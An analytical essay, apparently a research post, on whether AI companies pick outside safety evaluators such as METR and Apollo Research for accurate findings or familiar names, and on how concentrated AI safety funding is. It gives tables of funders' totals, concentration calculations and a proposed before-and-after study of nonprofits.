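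Published criticism is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that wanted only praise would avoid an evaluator who might write that, but one that wanted a credible evaluator would also accept some criticism, because readers have little reason to trust praise from someone who never criticizes.

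Changes that follow criticism are a more useful test. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated. If METR's objections led to the revisions, Anthropic was using the findings. But revising a report takes little effort, so a better test would be whether a finding ever delayed a model.

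Some evidence suggests that companies have not always put accuracy first. In 2025 METR complained that it had little time to test two new OpenAI models (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). OpenAI denied compromising on safety. A rush to release products would explain the short deadline, but it would also mean that OpenAI was willing to release the models before METR could test them thoroughly.

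Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. If so, companies spent years commissioning tests that were badly suited to some of the worst risks. They may have done this because they mainly wanted the evaluators' names, or because nobody yet understood where the risks would arise. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it does the deeper kind of evaluation it recommends.

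The choice of evaluators raises further doubts. METR and Apollo Research appear in both OpenAI's 2025 survey answer and its 2026 program, which could reflect either their quality or just their name recognition. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies. Such ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they could lead a company to choose an evaluator it knows over a better one it doesn't.

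Outside pressure also creates demand for independent evaluators. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with them, and OpenAI says its program meets its own commitments under that accord. To keep such a promise, a company needs an evaluator that others will accept, whatever the company thinks of the findings.

Governments do not judge evaluations independently of each other either. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes how Britain, the United States and Japan set up institutes centered on safety evaluations within a few months of each other. The British example strongly influenced the other two. Their shared interest in evaluations may therefore be closer to one government's judgement than to three separate judgements.

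| Observation | If users want accurate findings | If users want credible names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before choosing, a company tests candidates on models with planted faults | Likely | Unlikely |
| An unknown group with better test scores replaces a famous one | Likely | Unlikely |
| The company commissions evaluations it never announces | Often | Rarely |
| A famous evaluator misses a serious fault, and only insiders find out | The company replaces it | The company keeps it |
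| An evaluator finds a serious problem just before a launch | The company delays the launch | The company launches on schedule and publishes the report |

The fourth row holds only if the missed fault stays secret, because a public failure would also ruin the evaluator's reputation. The last row matters most for safety. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that these programs may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

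On the evidence so far, companies probably want both good research and well-known names. Long placements and private technical work would be hard to explain if companies wanted only the names, but public pledges and reliance on a few familiar groups suggest that names matter too. The easiest way to learn more would be to test candidates on planted faults. Anthropic could start now, because its staff helped build AuditBench and could plant new faults that no candidate has seen.

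## Using changes in funding as a test

DiMaggio and Powell expected a field that relies on one source of support to be more uniform than a field with several. If safety nonprofits resemble each other because most of them depend on one foundation, they should become less alike as their money comes from more places. If they resemble each other because the shared practices work, a new funder gives them no reason to change, and they should stay alike.

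However, if nonprofits still resemble each other after their funder changes, that is only weak evidence for the competitive explanation, because resemblance from imitation, professional norms or a common cause would also last. Some hypothetical probabilities show how lopsided the test is.

| Process | Chance that the resemblance lasts after funding spreads |
| --- | --- |
| Funder pressure | 0.3 |
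| Imitation | 0.8 |
| Professional norms | 0.9 |
| Selection or learning | 0.9 |
| Common cause | 0.9 |

The average probability of lasting resemblance across the three institutional processes is 0.67. Lasting resemblance therefore favors the competitive explanation over the institutional one by only 0.9 / 0.67, or about 1.35 to 1, and doesn't favor it over a common cause at all. Weakening resemblance would favor the institutional explanation over the competitive one by 0.33 / 0.1, or 3.3 to 1. But resemblance may also weaken because a careful funder held its grantees to a sound practice and a less careful one lets them drop it.

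### How concentrated the money is

Manifund, a platform for small public grants, keeps a list of the main AI safety funders. The 1 November edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these totals, several of which are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
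| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (before August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
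| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 409 / 566, or 72 percent, to 1,000 / 1,852, or 54 percent. The sum of squared shares, which would be 1 if a single funder gave everything, takes the other funders into account as well:

2025: 173,368 / 566.2² = 0.54

2026: 1,130,922 / 1,852² = 0.33

The top number in each line is the sum of the squared amounts. Dividing 1 by each result gives an effective number of funders, which rises from 1.8 to 3.0.

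### Correcting the totals

Much of that fall depends on money that funders may not have given yet. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. By November it had not published a list of the grants, and the $250 million figure is Manifund's estimate. Longview, which mainly advises large donors, listed $200 million as its goal on a hiring page it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and its focus areas include animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing this year and Longview gave only as much as it did in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 68 percent.

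The two figures for Coefficient Giving also cover different things. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. It counts biosecurity separately, although Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. Coefficient Giving's comparable figure for 2025 is $351 million. Manifund's $409 million combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, including one for global catastrophic risks in general. Using $351 million lowers the 2025 share to 69 percent.

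Some money is counted twice or listed under another funder's name. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. When Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors fund projects jointly, launched in July, its tentative donor list included about $5 million from him for the first round. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and now makes small grants, received $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. Manifund doubts that such overlaps change the overall picture, and their effect is small for Moskovitz's gifts.

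| Version | Coefficient Giving's share | Sum of squared shares | Effective number of funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, with the comparable $351 million | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2026, as listed | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, with Moskovitz's other gifts moved to Coefficient Giving | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 2026, if OpenAI Foundation gives nothing and Longview repeats 2025 | 68% | 0.48 | 2.1 |

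Funding has probably become less concentrated, but if the second and last rows are the right ones to compare, its concentration has hardly changed. The 2025 figures also omit Astralis, which spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025.

Annual totals are also a weak measure because many of the new grants run for several years. Epoch AI's grant covers three years, so money that Coefficient Giving commits in 2026 will still pay salaries in 2028. One $160 million grant to Resolution makes up 16 percent of Coefficient Giving's expected total for the year. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share would be just under 50 percent, though every other nonprofit's funding would be the same.

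Funding for a field can become less concentrated while its nonprofits stay just as dependent on their funders. Suppose ten nonprofits get all their money from Coefficient Giving, and ten new ones open with all their money from the OpenAI Foundation. If the two groups receive equal amounts, the largest funder's share of the field's funding falls from 100 to 50 percent, but every nonprofit still has only one funder. The test therefore has to track each nonprofit's dependence separately.

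Counting a nonprofit's funders isn't enough either, because one of them may supply most of the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters for 2025. The Longterm Wiki database entry *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records one grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. If the entry is right and the total was close to $30 million, Coefficient Giving supplied about 95 percent of it.

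### When several funders act as one

Suppose five funders each turn down an unusual but good project 40 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 1 percent (0.4⁵). If they all follow the same adviser, the chance is 40 percent, the same as with one funder. A director who knows this has as much reason to please the adviser as a director with a single funder has to please that funder.

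Quite a few people have worked with more than one safety funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz among the twelve people who evaluated its grants, and both now evaluate grants for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety program, and that program's former leader moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July. Funders also work together directly. Astralis and Macroscopic are jointly running a call for proposals worth about $10 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026).

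Some of this coordination is deliberate. Lightcone Commons offers to help donors share project costs and to make it easy for them to defer to its evaluators. This saves everyone time, and the evaluators may judge better than a busy donor. But ten donors who defer to the same evaluators add little independent judgement, even if they give a lot of money.

Donors who never meet can follow the same advice. Coefficient Giving reports in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. A nonprofit's accounts may show their gifts as money from other sources even when Coefficient Giving recommended the nonprofit.

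Funders can also gain and lose money together. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that the wealth of Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation depends heavily on AI. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks what a crash in the value of AI companies would do. A nonprofit with four such funders could lose all of them in the same year.

Still, organizations that share a donor may have been judged by different people. Moskovitz's $29 million went through a process in which twelve outside recommenders evaluated the applications. The fund had expected its Freedom Track, one of three groups of applications, to receive $2 million to $4 million, but it received $31 million, the most of any track. Decisions at Coefficient Giving are also less centralized than they look, because a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person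 besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

There is also one clear case of a funder acting independently, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and was glad that the fund had already been paying for some of that work. A technical group with an unfashionable idea in 2024 therefore had another funder to approach.

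The right way to count funders therefore depends on the kind of pressure. Moskovitz's gifts should count as one source, whichever fund they pass through, if the worry is that one person could stop paying. For a shared blind spot, it makes more sense to group funders by who evaluates the proposals.

Gaps in what funders support might reveal a shared blind spot, but they are hard to interpret. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that public campaigning remains very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Vael Gates founded a campaigning group, so this isn't a neutral view. Funders may share a prejudice against campaigning, or they may have separately, and perhaps correctly, concluded that it does little good.

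### Following nonprofits before and after

A fair test would compare nonprofits whose funding broadened with nonprofits of similar age, size, topic and budget growth whose funding did not. Funding could count as broadened if the largest funder's share of a nonprofit's income fell by at least 30 percentage points, after grouping funders with the same donor and spreading multi-year grants over the years they cover.

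It also matters whether a nonprofit could survive losing its largest funder. If a nonprofit spends $2 million a year and has $1 million in reserve, the reserve would last seven and a half months after the loss of a funder that provides 80 percent of its budget. If the funder provided 40 percent, the reserve would last 15 months, which is probably long enough to find another. A fall in the largest funder's share from 95 to 65 percent meets the 30-point rule, but the director may be just as anxious about losing that funder.

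Researchers should choose the traits before looking at any results. They might pick ten, such as a nonprofit's main research topic, the length of its fellowship, where it publishes and whether it sets yearly targets. The score for each set of nonprofits is the share of traits that a pair has in common, averaged over all pairs in the set.

| Nonprofits | Before | Three years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
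| Funding broadened | 70% | 55% | −15 points |
| Funding did not broaden | 68% | 65% | −3 points |

The difference between the changes, −15 − (−3) = −12 points, estimates the effect of broader funding. Anything that affects both sets equally, such as new AI models, cancels out. A difference that large would support the funder pressure explanation. If both sets changed by about 3 points, funder pressure would look unlikely, and the competitive explanation would gain only slight support.

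The test is much more informative when combined with evidence about technical performance, for example if the main funder favors two practices, one of which has done well in blind tests and the other badly.

| Explanation | Practice that tested well | Practice that tested badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funder pressure | Nonprofits with broader funding drop it more often | They drop this one more often too |
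| Learning from performance | Both sets keep it | Both sets drop it |
| Selection on performance | Its users grow in both sets | Its users shrink or close in both sets |
| Imitation or professional norms | Both sets keep it | Both sets keep it |
| Common cause | Both sets keep it while the cause lasts | Both sets keep it while the cause lasts |

The two practices differ only in the learning and selection rows. If nonprofits keep practices that tested well and drop those that tested badly, regardless of who funds them, that would be good evidence for the competitive explanation.

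Some of the data for this test already exists. *Announcing Trace* describes a database, also from Manifund, that lets anyone look up grants by recipient or funder, and by November it held more than 4,900 grants. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a project that could provide a baseline. In spring 2026, just before this year's surge in funding, a contractor for MATS estimated the staff and spending of every AI safety organization they could find. MATS is expected to publish the results.

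The grant records have serious gaps, however. Manifund (2026) cautions that Trace uses best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. Trace itemizes only 9 percent of its estimate of what the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given. At the start of November, Coefficient Giving's public database lacked both the Resolution grant and Redwood Research's latest one, so a study that relied on it would understate how much two of the largest grantees depend on Coefficient Giving. Researchers would do better to ask nonprofits for their accounts.

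Funders also have influence beyond their money. The contractor kept seeing the same names in senior positions at different organizations, and learned that these people had often funded the groups they now led or advised. A donor who provides 10 percent of the budget and sits on the board may affect plans more than a foundation that provides half.

This test would take years. A nonprofit could change how it writes reports within a year, but changing its projects would take longer because it has hired staff for the current ones and promised funders that it will finish them. Its first real chance to change direction may come when a two- or three-year grant ends. For grants made in 2026, that would be 2028 or 2029, so a check after one year would probably find little change even if funder pressure were strong.

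### Which nonprofits attract new funders

The greatest danger is self-selection, because nonprofits partly choose whether to broaden their funding. Those with excellent results can attract a second funder more easily and have good reason to keep doing what they do, so comparing them with weaker groups would make practices look more lasting than they are. Nonprofits that already disagree with their main funder have the strongest motive to look elsewhere. They would have changed course anyway, so including them would make funder pressure look stronger than it is. Researchers can partly check for self-selection by seeing whether the nonprofits that broadened their funding were already growing less similar to the others before the funding changed.

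Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want it to provide only a minority of their money, so each dollar they raise elsewhere can let them accept about one more from Coefficient Giving's main donor. A nonprofit at that limit that raises $1 million elsewhere might therefore grow by $2 million. Any change in its work could come from having more money rather than from being more independent, so the comparison nonprofits need to have grown by a similar amount.

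Policy groups have their own reasons to choose particular donors. Coefficient Giving notes that right-of-center groups benefit from identifiably right-of-center funders, and European groups from European ones. A group that adds such a funder may exchange one set of expectations for another.

Funding changes that the nonprofits did not cause would give cleaner evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over certain kinds of grants, which is unrelated to any one grantee's performance. Researchers could compare projects that had relied on the fund with similar ones that had not. But many of its grants went to individuals, so there may be few organizations to study.

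Another comparison is between regions. Astralis focuses on Asia and Europe, so a European policy institute gained a potential funder that an American one did not, regardless of the quality of its work. But European laws and politics may change in the same years and also affect what European groups do.

The largest outside change in funding may still be to come. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Safety nonprofits had no control over when the company went public. If much of this money goes to AI safety, the fairest comparison would be between groups that narrowly won a grant from a new donor and groups that narrowly missed one. The comparison would be a poor test if the new donors all hired the same advisers as the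 old ones. So far, most of the growth in funding has come from familiar sources. The July post that launched Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

Researchers could also study the opposite change, from many funders to one. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four people with small grantmaking budgets gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. If Timaeus's researchers have since moved towards Coefficient Giving's priorities, funder pressure could explain the shift, but so could their new colleagues or having far more money.

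### What funders report about grantees' plans

Coefficient Giving has given the most direct account of a funder changing what its grantees do. Its grantmakers encourage nonprofits to think about how they could spend more, including on computing power and on higher salaries to compete for talent. This could make grantees more alike if they all respond by hiring the same kind of researcher. But the examples, Redwood and Epoch, concern the size of the groups' plans. Coefficient Giving doesn't report that either group dropped or took up a topic to suit it, and both might have asked for more money without encouragement.

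It has also tried to reduce its influence by occasionally matching other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, to encourage grantees to look for more funders. A foundation that wanted obedient grantees would probably not do this.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been more open about what it won't support. The company that runs its grant rounds does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October the fund withdrew a recommended grant because the recipient had made public statements that the fund considered contrary to its values. Other applicants could easily conclude that they should be careful about what they say. Only drafts and internal emails from before and after the announcement would show whether any of them changed their plans, and no funder has published these.
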